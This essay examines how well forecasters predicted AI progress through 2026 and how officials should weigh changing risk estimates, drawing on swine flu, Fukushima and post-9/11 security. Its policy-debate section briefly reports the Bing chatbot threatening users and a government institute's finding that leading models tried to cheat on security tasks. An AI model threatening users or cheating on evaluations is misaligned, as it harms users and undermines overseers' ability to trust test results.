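The benchmark forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2025, 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have nearly mastered FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030. The best score reached 94% in September 2026.

OpenAI's October release astonished even mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' collection of responses, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized a favorite technique from his own papers in the solutions to two unrelated problems. The site asked volunteers for gut reactions, and people who had expected the results had less reason to respond.

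Some people may deny that they were surprised. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics say that of course AI could do the latest thing, then name something else that would really change their minds. He doesn't count how many people do this, but the habit is easy to detect in anyone who wrote a conditional forecast beforehand.

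In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably right at the time, but that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. He had doubted them partly because language models seemed poor at producing new insights, and the mathematical results removed that reason. He was right to let a surprise in mathematics change his view of AI forecasting, because he could name the assumption that connected the two.

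### Todd's scoring of his own forecasts

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for AI companies' hype. Nineteen months later he scored his own and others' forecasts, and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. His formal forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
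|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion at the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |

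By Todd's count, three of these fell inside the ranges he had given. His forecasts for the other two were much too slow, though he had been more bullish than most of the panel on the two benchmarks. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion in July. Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

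Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the result towards "too slow", for the same reason as in Alexander's table. A benchmark forecast for December can prove too low by October, but it can't prove too high until the year ends. The revenue forecast, the one that may turn out too high, is still open. Todd also has an interest in the outcome, since it vindicates an article that people mocked, although he is frank about his own misses. The gaps on the two benchmarks are too large for either problem to explain.

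His reasons for the misses are more useful than the score. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to the old rate, so he often forecast a number halfway between the two. He also didn't appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

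Unlike the mistake about scores, forecasting halfway between the two trends may not have been an error. If Todd thought the trends equally likely, a number near the middle was a sensible single guess, even though it was sure to be wrong whichever trend held.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its forecast revisions with reasons, so readers can see roughly how much of each change came from events and how much from changes in method. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the median forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

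| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress than expected in AI programming |
| Later in 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods and new data |

The 2025 revision moved the group's dates later. When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Lifland's median for a slightly harder milestone was 2030. The new model's date for full automation of programming was about three years later than the old model's, mostly because the group assumed that partly automated research would speed up AI progress less. The group had changed how it interpreted evidence, which it could have done in a year without any AI news.

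Early in 2026 the group also estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Slowing the whole scenario to that pace would put the climb from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Adding that assumption moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030, so the same observation changed the forecast by different amounts depending on the model.

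The spring revision reversed most of this within about three months. Progress in coding agents had beaten the group's expectations, METR's time horizons had kept growing fast, and yearly revenue from Anthropic's coding product had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Without any surprises, Kokotajlo's median would have been about 3.6 years away in April, but his new median was about 2.2 years away. This amounted to assuming either that the remaining progress would happen 60% faster or that AI had already made about 40% of it, which is a lot to conclude from one season of news. Replacing METR's old doubling time since 2023 (165 days) with its revised one (131 days) would by itself cut a wait of 3.6 years to about 2.9, although most of that revision came from METR's new tasks and not from the models.

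For the third revision, the group added a method based on "uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work when they use AI. Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and set the automated coder's arrival at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. He thought present uplift could plausibly be as low as about 1.04, which would make the wait nearly four years. Some of the uplift data come from surveys of AI company staff, who may overrate their own tools.

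The group also clarified that its dates assume progress as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. It admitted that some members had always assumed this, although its documents implied otherwise. This makes the new dates harder to compare with old ones, because a later date could once have reflected an expectation that governments would intervene.

The record doesn't establish that forecasters overreacted when they moved their dates later and then earlier. The move in 2025 came largely from a better model and the move in 2026 largely from events, so they weren't reversing themselves over the same kind of news. The reversal does suggest that they had been too sure of the old model. Lifland had distrusted it, keeping his own median at 2030 when the model's estimate was December 2028, and he thinks this instinct served him well. A median date alone isn't enough for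 the belief-movement test to determine whether forecasters overreacted. Their ranges were also very wide. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195, so his overall view of the future was much less changeable than his median.

### Where forecasters expected too much

The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI. The AI Digest respondents made the same mistake for 2025 and also overestimated AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems. In *AI 2027*, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project sees no sign of that.

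Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart has worked well for predicting capabilities, but nobody has an equivalent method for predicting what voters or governments will do.

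Famous predictions by individuals have a poor record too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The Ledger picks the most attention-getting predictions, which are seldom the most careful. Also, a prediction that comes true nine months late counts as wrong on a yes-or-no question but only slightly off on a question about dates.

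### Whether repeated misses show underreaction

The misses on mathematics, coding benchmarks, time horizons and revenue were mostly in one direction, and many people conclude that forecasters keep updating too little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the underlying argument in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. People easily discount a danger while it is abstract, then become frightened when they see a powerful system for themselves. If they can foresee that reaction and think it would be justified, they should already be more worried. Suppose someone in 2025 gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and would have put the risk of an AI disaster at 10% if it did. Her overall estimate of that risk in 2025 should then have been at least 6%.

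Gregory Lewis had in effect answered part of this in 2022, when he responded to Yudkowsky's mockery of people who slowly update in directions that a better reasoner could see coming. Lewis argued that such a drift can be consistent with the rule that expected future belief must equal present belief. Someone who thinks a president has a 60% chance of re-election should expect most of the coming news to favor him. Her estimate might rise to 63% two times in three and fall to 54% the third time, which still averages 60%. A good forecaster's record could therefore show a year of small increases.

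Deadlines make the drift stronger. LEAP's forecast gave a 60% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by 2040. If the chance of a solution was the same each year, a forecaster should have lowered this to 58% after one year without a solution and to 46% after five, or raised it to nearly 100% if a solution appeared. Her forecast was therefore most likely to decline slowly and predictably.

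Lewis's argument is correct, but it accounts for only some of what happened. A person who gives fast progress a 60% chance should expect to drift towards it, while a person who gives it 10% should expect to drift away. Without a breakthrough, these skewed odds would have moved doubtful researchers' forecasts a little further from fast progress every year. So when people who thought fast progress unlikely move towards it year after year, that is evidence of underreaction, though not proof. One reader of Lewis's essay guessed that a predictable drift is about twice as likely if forecasters are sluggish as if they are updating correctly, but admitted making up the number.

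The misses also aren't independent, because most of the questions depend on how fast AI improves in general. If each of nine forecasts were independently as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that all nine would be too low is 1 in 512. Now suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each forecast has a 90% chance of being too low if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The chance that all nine are too low is then 19%.

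This makes the misses weaker evidence that the forecasters update too slowly. For people who update correctly, fast progress is an even bet, while sluggish people set their forecasts so low that progress has an 80% chance of being fast by their standards. Any single forecast has a 50% chance of being too low in the first group and a 74% chance in the second. Treating nine misses as independent gives a likelihood ratio of (0.74/0.5)^9, or 34, in favor of sluggishness. The correct ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, because all nine questions revealed the same fact. Adding another ten benchmarks would hardly raise it.

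Misses in separate periods are stronger evidence than misses on extra benchmarks, because forecasters have a chance to correct themselves between periods. Three consecutive periods of misses in the same direction would give a ratio of about 4. The actual record is weaker. The 2016 panel's forecasts were balanced, the 2022 panel's were far too slow, the median forecasts for 2025's benchmarks were "pretty good" according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and LEAP's forecasts for 2026 were again too slow. LEAP's forecast of 3.4 hours was also low compared with a trend that METR had already published. This gap is better evidence of underreaction than the outcome, because it doesn't depend on whether 2026 happened to be a fast year.

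A forecaster who raised every AI estimate to make up for these misses would be correcting too broadly, because she would have done better on mathematics and revenue but worse on public concern. Lewis suggests a more exact check, which is whether someone's later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than her first. If events she initially gives 70% happen 70% of the time, but events she gives 70% after several updates happen 85% of the time, she is updating too slowly on the news in between.

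## Deciding whether a changed belief calls for a changed policy

A forecast can change a great deal without changing what a government should do. Suppose criminals using AI might carry out an attack that does $10 billion of damage in the next five years, and an official can spend $200 million on a measure that halves the chance of it. If that chance is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × p × $10 billion. This exceeds $200 million when p is above 4%. In general,

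threshold = cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × size of the harm)

| Change in the forecast | Likelihood ratio | Net benefit before | Net benefit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 2.6 | −$100 million | +$50 million |
| 30% to 60% | 3.5 | +$1.3 billion | +$2.8 billion |

The move from 2% to 5% reverses the decision. The move from 30% to 60% takes stronger evidence and covers ten times as many percentage points, but the official should already have bought the measure at 30%, so the larger move matters only if she has something else to buy. For example, a further measure that removes the rest of the risk for $2 billion is worth buying when the probability is above 40%.

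Approving the $200 million measure at a forecast of 2% would be an overcorrection, a post-shock policy change that costs more than the expected losses it prevents. Mistakes close to the threshold cost little. An official loses an expected $50 million by approving the measure on a forecast of 5% when the evidence warrants 3%, or by rejecting it on a forecast of 3% when the evidence warrants 5%. Rejecting it when the evidence warrants 30% loses an expected $1.3 billion.

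### Measures and harms that cannot be undone

The 4% threshold assumes that the official must decide today. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what changes if she can wait and learn. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. It knows what the farmland would earn, but not yet what the forest is worth. It can clear a forest later that it keeps today, but it can't bring back one that it has cleared. So it should clear the forest now only if

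D₀ + D₁ > V₀ + E[max(D₁, V₁)]

D₀ and D₁ are the benefits of farming now and later, V₀ and V₁ are the benefits of the forest now and later, and E is the average over what the government might learn. The right-hand side is the value of waiting, because a government that waits can choose the better use once it knows V₁. The option value of waiting is the right-hand side minus the value of the best choice available without waiting.

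In the attack example, let the official's 5% be an average of two cases. There is a 20% chance that criminals can get serious help from the new models, which would make the chance of an attack 21%. Otherwise it is 1%. A study will settle the matter in a year, no attack can happen before then, and the government can't recover the $200 million once it has spent it. Acting now is worth $50 million. If she waits, she will buy the measure only if the danger is real, which is worth

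20% × ($1,050 million − $200 million) = $170 million

She should wait, even though 5% is above the threshold. Waiting has an option value of $120 million because it gives her an 80% chance of avoiding a purchase that would lose $150 million.

The answer changes again if an attack could come while she waits. Suppose three-quarters of the danger falls in the first year. Waiting then protects against only the last quarter and is worth $12.5 million, so she should act now. The two options are equally good when 57% of the danger falls in the first year. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where a government can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions and can't reverse the warming that results from delay.

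If the government could instead repair most of the damage, leaving a lasting loss of only $3 billion, the threshold would rise to 13% and a forecast of 5% would no longer justify the measure. If it could cancel the measure after the study and recover $180 million, a year of protection would cost only $20 million. Acting now would then be worthwhile even at 2%, because most of the danger falls in the first year.

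Option value therefore favors whichever choice leaves the other one open, whether or not that choice is to regulate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can't recall an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, after releasing it. Such a release is irreversible, like clearing the forest, so Arrow and Fisher's argument can favor delaying it as well as delaying a costly law.

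### The time a measure takes to work

Suppose again that no attack can happen for a year, but that three-quarters of the danger falls in the year after that. If the measure works immediately, the official should wait for the study, but if it takes a year to set up, waiting would leave her unprotected in the most dangerous year. Waiting is then worth $12.5 million and acting now is still worth $50 million, so she should act without waiting for the study.

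A measure can also be too slow to be worth adopting. If it takes a year to set up and three-quarters of the danger falls in that year, it can affect only the remaining quarter, and the threshold for adopting it rises to 16%. An official who puts the probability at 5% should look for a faster measure.

This problem is common in AI policy because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major laws usually take years. The official should judge a law by the danger she expects when it takes effect. Suppose she puts the chance of an attack in the next five years at 2%, but expects that five-year figure to double every year. For a law that takes two years, the relevant figure is 8%, so she can be right to start work on it today. She also has to allow for the law going out of date. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain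 amount of computing power, but developers now get large gains by using more computing power when a model answers, which those rules may not account for.

### Information that will arrive soon

The value of information to a decision-maker is how much better she can expect to do by choosing with it than without it. At 2%, the official should reject the measure, but there is still a 5% chance that the models give criminals serious help, in which case buying the measure would gain $850 million. A conclusive study would therefore be worth up to $42.5 million to her. Most studies are less reliable, so the table also shows one that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The table's values assume that waiting for the study does no harm.

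| Chance of an attack | Best decision without a study | Value of a conclusive study | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Reject | $42.5 million | $5.5 million |
| 5% | Buy | $120 million | $62 million |
| 11% | Buy | $75 million | $0 |

At a 5% chance, she should wait for the unreliable study if the delay costs her less than $62 million. At 11%, she shouldn't wait, because even a reassuring result would only lower the chance to 5%, and she would still buy the measure. Before asking for more research, an official should ask which results would change her decision, because research that can't change it doesn't justify a delay.

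Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the option value of waiting can't exceed the value of information in the decision. He also found that some standard conclusions need changing when the choice isn't all or nothing. Governments can often pay for part of a measure while they wait to learn more.

### Probability neglect

All of these calculations fail if the official ignores the probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that people under strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock at the same two probabilities, the medians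 were $7 and $10.

Someone who valued protection from an attack in that way would pay 70% as much for it at a 1% chance of attack as at a 99% chance. If the protection halves the chance of a $10 billion loss, it is worth about $5 billion when that chance is 99% and $50 million when it is 1%. At 1%, she would pay about $3.5 billion for it. Any chance above zero would persuade her to buy the protection, so she would have no effective threshold.

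Sunstein's own survey is weaker evidence. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average answer rose from $71 to $194 with a plain description of the cancer, and from $133 to $241 with a gruesome one. That fits his theory, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. The payments in both studies were hypothetical.

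Better forecasting doesn't fix probability neglect, because someone can have a good estimate and fail to use it. A vivid event can also make people overestimate a probability, but a forecaster might catch that error in her log of updates. Sunstein thinks people pay more attention to probability when they can see the consequences of neglecting it. An official can therefore write down the cost of a measure and the threshold for adopting it before an incident, when the harm is less vivid.

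People also neglect dangers they can't picture. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt after hearing that the chance of dying on one trip was 0.00000025. One person can reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people should expect 400 cases. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that vivid reminders can help by making people take precautions they would otherwise skip.

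### Catastrophes without reliable probabilities

Cost-benefit analysis works poorly for very rare and very large harms. Suppose the $200 million measure would also halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. This adds $500 million to the measure's expected benefit if that chance is 0.1%, but only $50 million if it is 0.01%. If the chance of the ordinary attack is 2%, the measure is worth buying in the first case but not in the second, and the official could not determine from past events which figure is right. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that nobody would survive, because no later years could make up for it.

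Sunstein accepts part of this objection. He says that when people can't assign probabilities at all, they might do well to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The OECD also leaves open how far its method applies to catastrophes of unknown probability, though it notes that waiting may help reveal the probabilities.

But maximin gives no weight to how likely the worst outcome is, and a restriction can have a terrible worst outcome too, such as the loss of a medicine that AI would have found before a pandemic. Forecasters also usually know something about the probabilities. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic was 0.15% to 13%. An official can test a measure at both ends of such a range. If it is worth adopting at 0.15%, she can adopt it without a more precise estimate, and if it isn't worth adopting even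 at 13%, she can probably reject it. She needs to decide how much caution a catastrophe deserves only if the measure is worth adopting at 13% but not at 0.15%.

### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Both the measures and the harm can be irreversible, and the report doesn't recommend a way to resolve the dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the term.

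In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before making "highly committal" policy. They called for research on how much AI adds to existing risk, and for a plan that matches policies to possible future conditions. Option value supports a higher standard for commitments that are hard to reverse. A plan made in advance would help officials resist probability neglect after an incident.

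*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. Tobacco companies and other industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

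Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but argue that it is a reason to impose reporting duties. This agrees with Arrow and Fisher, since waiting has option value only if the government learns something in the meantime.

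They go too far in calling the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible". At 2%, a study that is right 80% of the time is worth only $5.5 million, so a reporting duty that produced nothing better would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile. This comparison somewhat undervalues the reports, because they could also inform decisions about many other harms.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. A statement that several authors had unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. The ties are a reason to check the argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The two groups agree more than their language suggests, since Bommasani and his coauthors also wanted a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues say the article gave regulators no particular role in these.

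Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder, because no single standard of proof can suit every AI policy. The right standard depends on the cost of the measure, how much it would help and whether the government could undo it. In the attack example, the measure is worth its cost once there is a 15% chance that the models give criminals serious help. An official who required a chance above 50% would reject the measure at 49% and forgo about $340 million in expected net benefit. That standard would be right if the measure cost $550 million.

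In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will limit how fast it changes society. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense. They also want institutions to reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, they say governments should ask how to make clinical trials faster. They think slowing AI down can gain time, but that it obstructs progress when the goal is to preserve the status quo.

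Building resilience has an advantage over preventing a specific harm when nobody knows which harm is coming. Suppose there are five unrelated harms of $10 billion, each with a 2% chance of happening. Spending $200 million to halve the expected damage from one of them loses $100 million on average. Spending the same amount on backup systems and emergency staff that reduce the damage from all five by 30% gains $100 million on average. The argument about slow organizations is less reassuring for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released, while a hospital may take years to adopt it. Institutional reform is also slow, so it may come too late for some dangers.

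### The charges of panic and underreaction

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with AI's dangers. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense, and would regulate each use separately. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products. Khan also supported pursuing new rules alongside the old ones. If existing law is already effective, a new measure adds less. If the $200 million measure removed only another tenth of the risk instead of half, its threshold would rise from 4% to 20%.

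Others direct the charge at the alarm itself. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the AI researchers who warn of extinction are sincere but doesn't think their sincerity is a reason to believe them. He says nearly all of the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community. If so, its members' warnings are not fully independent. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't point to realistic policies. He doesn't think AI is safe, though, and neither he nor Karpf shows that the danger is below any particular threshold. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, makes the milder complaint that anxiety about AI is rational but September's public conversation about it was irresponsible.

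Williams (2026), in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, makes the opposite charge. He cites the July break-in at Hugging Face and a British government institute's finding that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on security tasks, and concludes that voluntary testing is weak protection. He says Congress has passed only one AI-specific bill this term. Parekh likewise found in September that governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting. Williams wants light rules for low-risk tools but mandatory outside testing and real penalties for powerful systems.

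Williams's argument doesn't depend on the most frightening forecasts. He notes that some industry leaders see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade. Even if the chance were 1% and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so a $200 million measure would pay for itself if it removed 2% of the risk. But Williams doesn't estimate how much risk his measures would remove. The number of new laws is also a poor measure of how much governments have done. The June suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, for example, required no new law.

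Lind and Williams could agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about policy, because they differ on how much new rules would add to existing law. Williams has the better case on mandatory testing. Existing law mostly punishes harm after it happens, and no company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues add that investigators may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep their risk management private. The prosecutors Lind relies on would therefore need the kind of evidence that mandatory testing produces.

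## What governments did after earlier shocks outside AI

People accused governments of panic and delay long before AI, and researchers have measured the losses from some of their decisions. A fair judgment of a decision has to consider what officials knew at the time as well as what happened next, because a good decision can have a bad outcome. If officials prepare for ten dangers that each have a 10% chance of happening, about nine of the preparations will look wasteful afterward, even if all ten were justified.

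### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, 13 soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, fell ill with swine flu, and one of them died. Blood tests suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. But investigators found no person-to-person spread outside the base.

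In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed what followed. When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these numbers. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo warning of "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later the health secretary told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Within five days of the meeting, and without any new evidence, officials were treating a pandemic that most of the experts thought unlikely as a certainty. The secretary had also assumed that a pandemic would be as deadly as the one in 1918, though the experts did not expect that.

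On 24 March President Ford announced a $135 million program to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and mid-December, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the program after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis. They put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, or about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a similar figure of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations.

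In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006), both insiders, defend a program that many people remember as a fiasco. They write that when lives are at stake, it is "better to err on the side of ...". They put the program's direct cost at $137 million and complain that newspapers reported $1.9 billion, the total for the spending bill that included it.

A rough calculation supports them more than the program's reputation does. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 30,000 Americans, far fewer than in 1918, and vaccinating everyone would have saved half of them. At a 2% chance of a pandemic, the program would save 300 lives on average, at a cost of $450,000 each. At 20%, it would save 3,000 lives. If officials had known about the side effect, they would have expected vaccinating 200 million people to cause about 100 deaths and 1,900 cases of paralysis. The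 program would still have been clearly worthwhile at 20%, but much less clearly at 2%.

Officials also had to decide whether to vaccinate people before a second outbreak. About three-quarters of the budget was for the vaccine itself. Manufacturers had to start production at once because they needed fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters, but the injections could wait. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer. CDC staff had already rejected storage because flu could spread through a city in the two weeks a shot takes to work.

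That was a serious objection. If waiting for a second outbreak would have halved the number of lives saved, it would have led to 1,500 more deaths on average at a 20% chance of a pandemic, and 150 more at a 2% chance. So vaccinating early was defensible given the March estimates, even allowing for the side effect.

By October the mass vaccination program was harder to defend, because the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without swine flu. If a virus capable of causing a pandemic had a 70% chance of reappearing somewhere by then, its absence should have lowered a 20% estimate that swine flu was such a virus to 7%, and a 2% estimate to 0.6%. But Ford's advisers had told him that the probability was "unknown", so he had no estimate to lower. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have decided whether to manufacture the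 vaccine separately from whether to begin mass vaccination, and that a second outbreak of a stated size could have triggered the injections.

The next administration handled a smaller decision better. In early 1977 a different flu broke out in a Florida nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. After a public meeting with outside experts, the new health secretary released the combined vaccine only for high-risk groups. The vaccine's risk of paralysis was the same as in December, but these people now faced a real danger from flu.

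### Nuclear power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany, which got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, took eight older reactors offline for testing almost immediately. In May it closed them permanently and decided to shut the other nine by 2022. The decision restored a deadline that an earlier government had negotiated and Angela Merkel's government had recently extended.

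Fukushima was weak evidence about German reactors, which face no comparable tsunami, but somewhat stronger evidence about how often severe accidents happen. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with one earlier disaster of this size, at Chernobyl in 1986. Counting Fukushima doubles the simple rate to one per 7,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would together have such an accident about once in 700 years.

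Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017. They trained an algorithm on power plant data to predict how much each plant would have generated without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from air pollution deaths, which the paper estimates at 1,100 a year in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life.

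The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even at €3 billion, avoiding one accident in 700 years would cost €2.1 trillion, so the closures would pay only if an accident did at least that much damage. Jarvis and colleagues also conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. But their method assumes renewable power would have grown just as fast without the closures, so the cost would be lower if the closures sped up that growth.

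The decision looks poor even without hindsight, because researchers already knew in 2011 that coal pollution kills people. The government took the oldest reactors offline for tests, which gave it time to compare the dangers, but it made the closures permanent about two months later. The policy was popular, and 81% of Germans still supported it in 2015. Popularity is a reason for an elected government to act, but it is weak evidence of whether the policy made people safer.

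Japan had a better case for stopping its reactors, since they faced the same earthquake risk and had the same regulators. But Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that the switch from nuclear power to fossil fuels raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

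That comparison depends on what counts as a death from the accident. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, but local authorities have attributed more than 2,000 in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath. A later version of the paper dropped the comparison from its abstract but kept the finding about cold weather. The finding means that each winter the reactors stayed shut led to additional deaths, which the government could have reduced by restarting reactors sooner or by helping people pay for heating. It doesn't show that Japan should have kept every reactor running in March 2011.

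### Security after September 11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and officials had good reason to expect more attacks. The US government took over airport screening, required stronger cockpit doors, put more armed marshals on flights and created a Department of Homeland Security. Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that the extra cost of domestic security over the following decade exceeded $1 trillion. They wrote for Nieman Watchdog that $580 billion of this was government spending, and the rest was private spending and the cost of delays and inconvenience.

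Mueller and Stewart calculate in *Terror, Security, and Money* that the spending would have had to foil up to 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010 to pay for itself. This number is so high partly because a single car bomb does limited damage. If an attack like September 11 costs $200 billion, spending $100 billion a year would break even by preventing one such attack every two years.

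In late 2001, an official could reasonably have feared frequent terrorist attacks. By 2011, after a quiet decade, that fear was much harder to justify, although successful prevention could also explain the quiet. Mueller and Stewart say that officials don't seem to have applied standard cost-benefit analysis, and that they focused on the worst case and neglected its probability. The early spending was therefore easier to defend than the failure to review it later.

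People's reactions to the attacks added to the death toll. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the following year because people drove instead of flying. Estimates for the last three months of 2001 range from about 350 to 1,000 deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* examines whether his argument commits the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals. Totals can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

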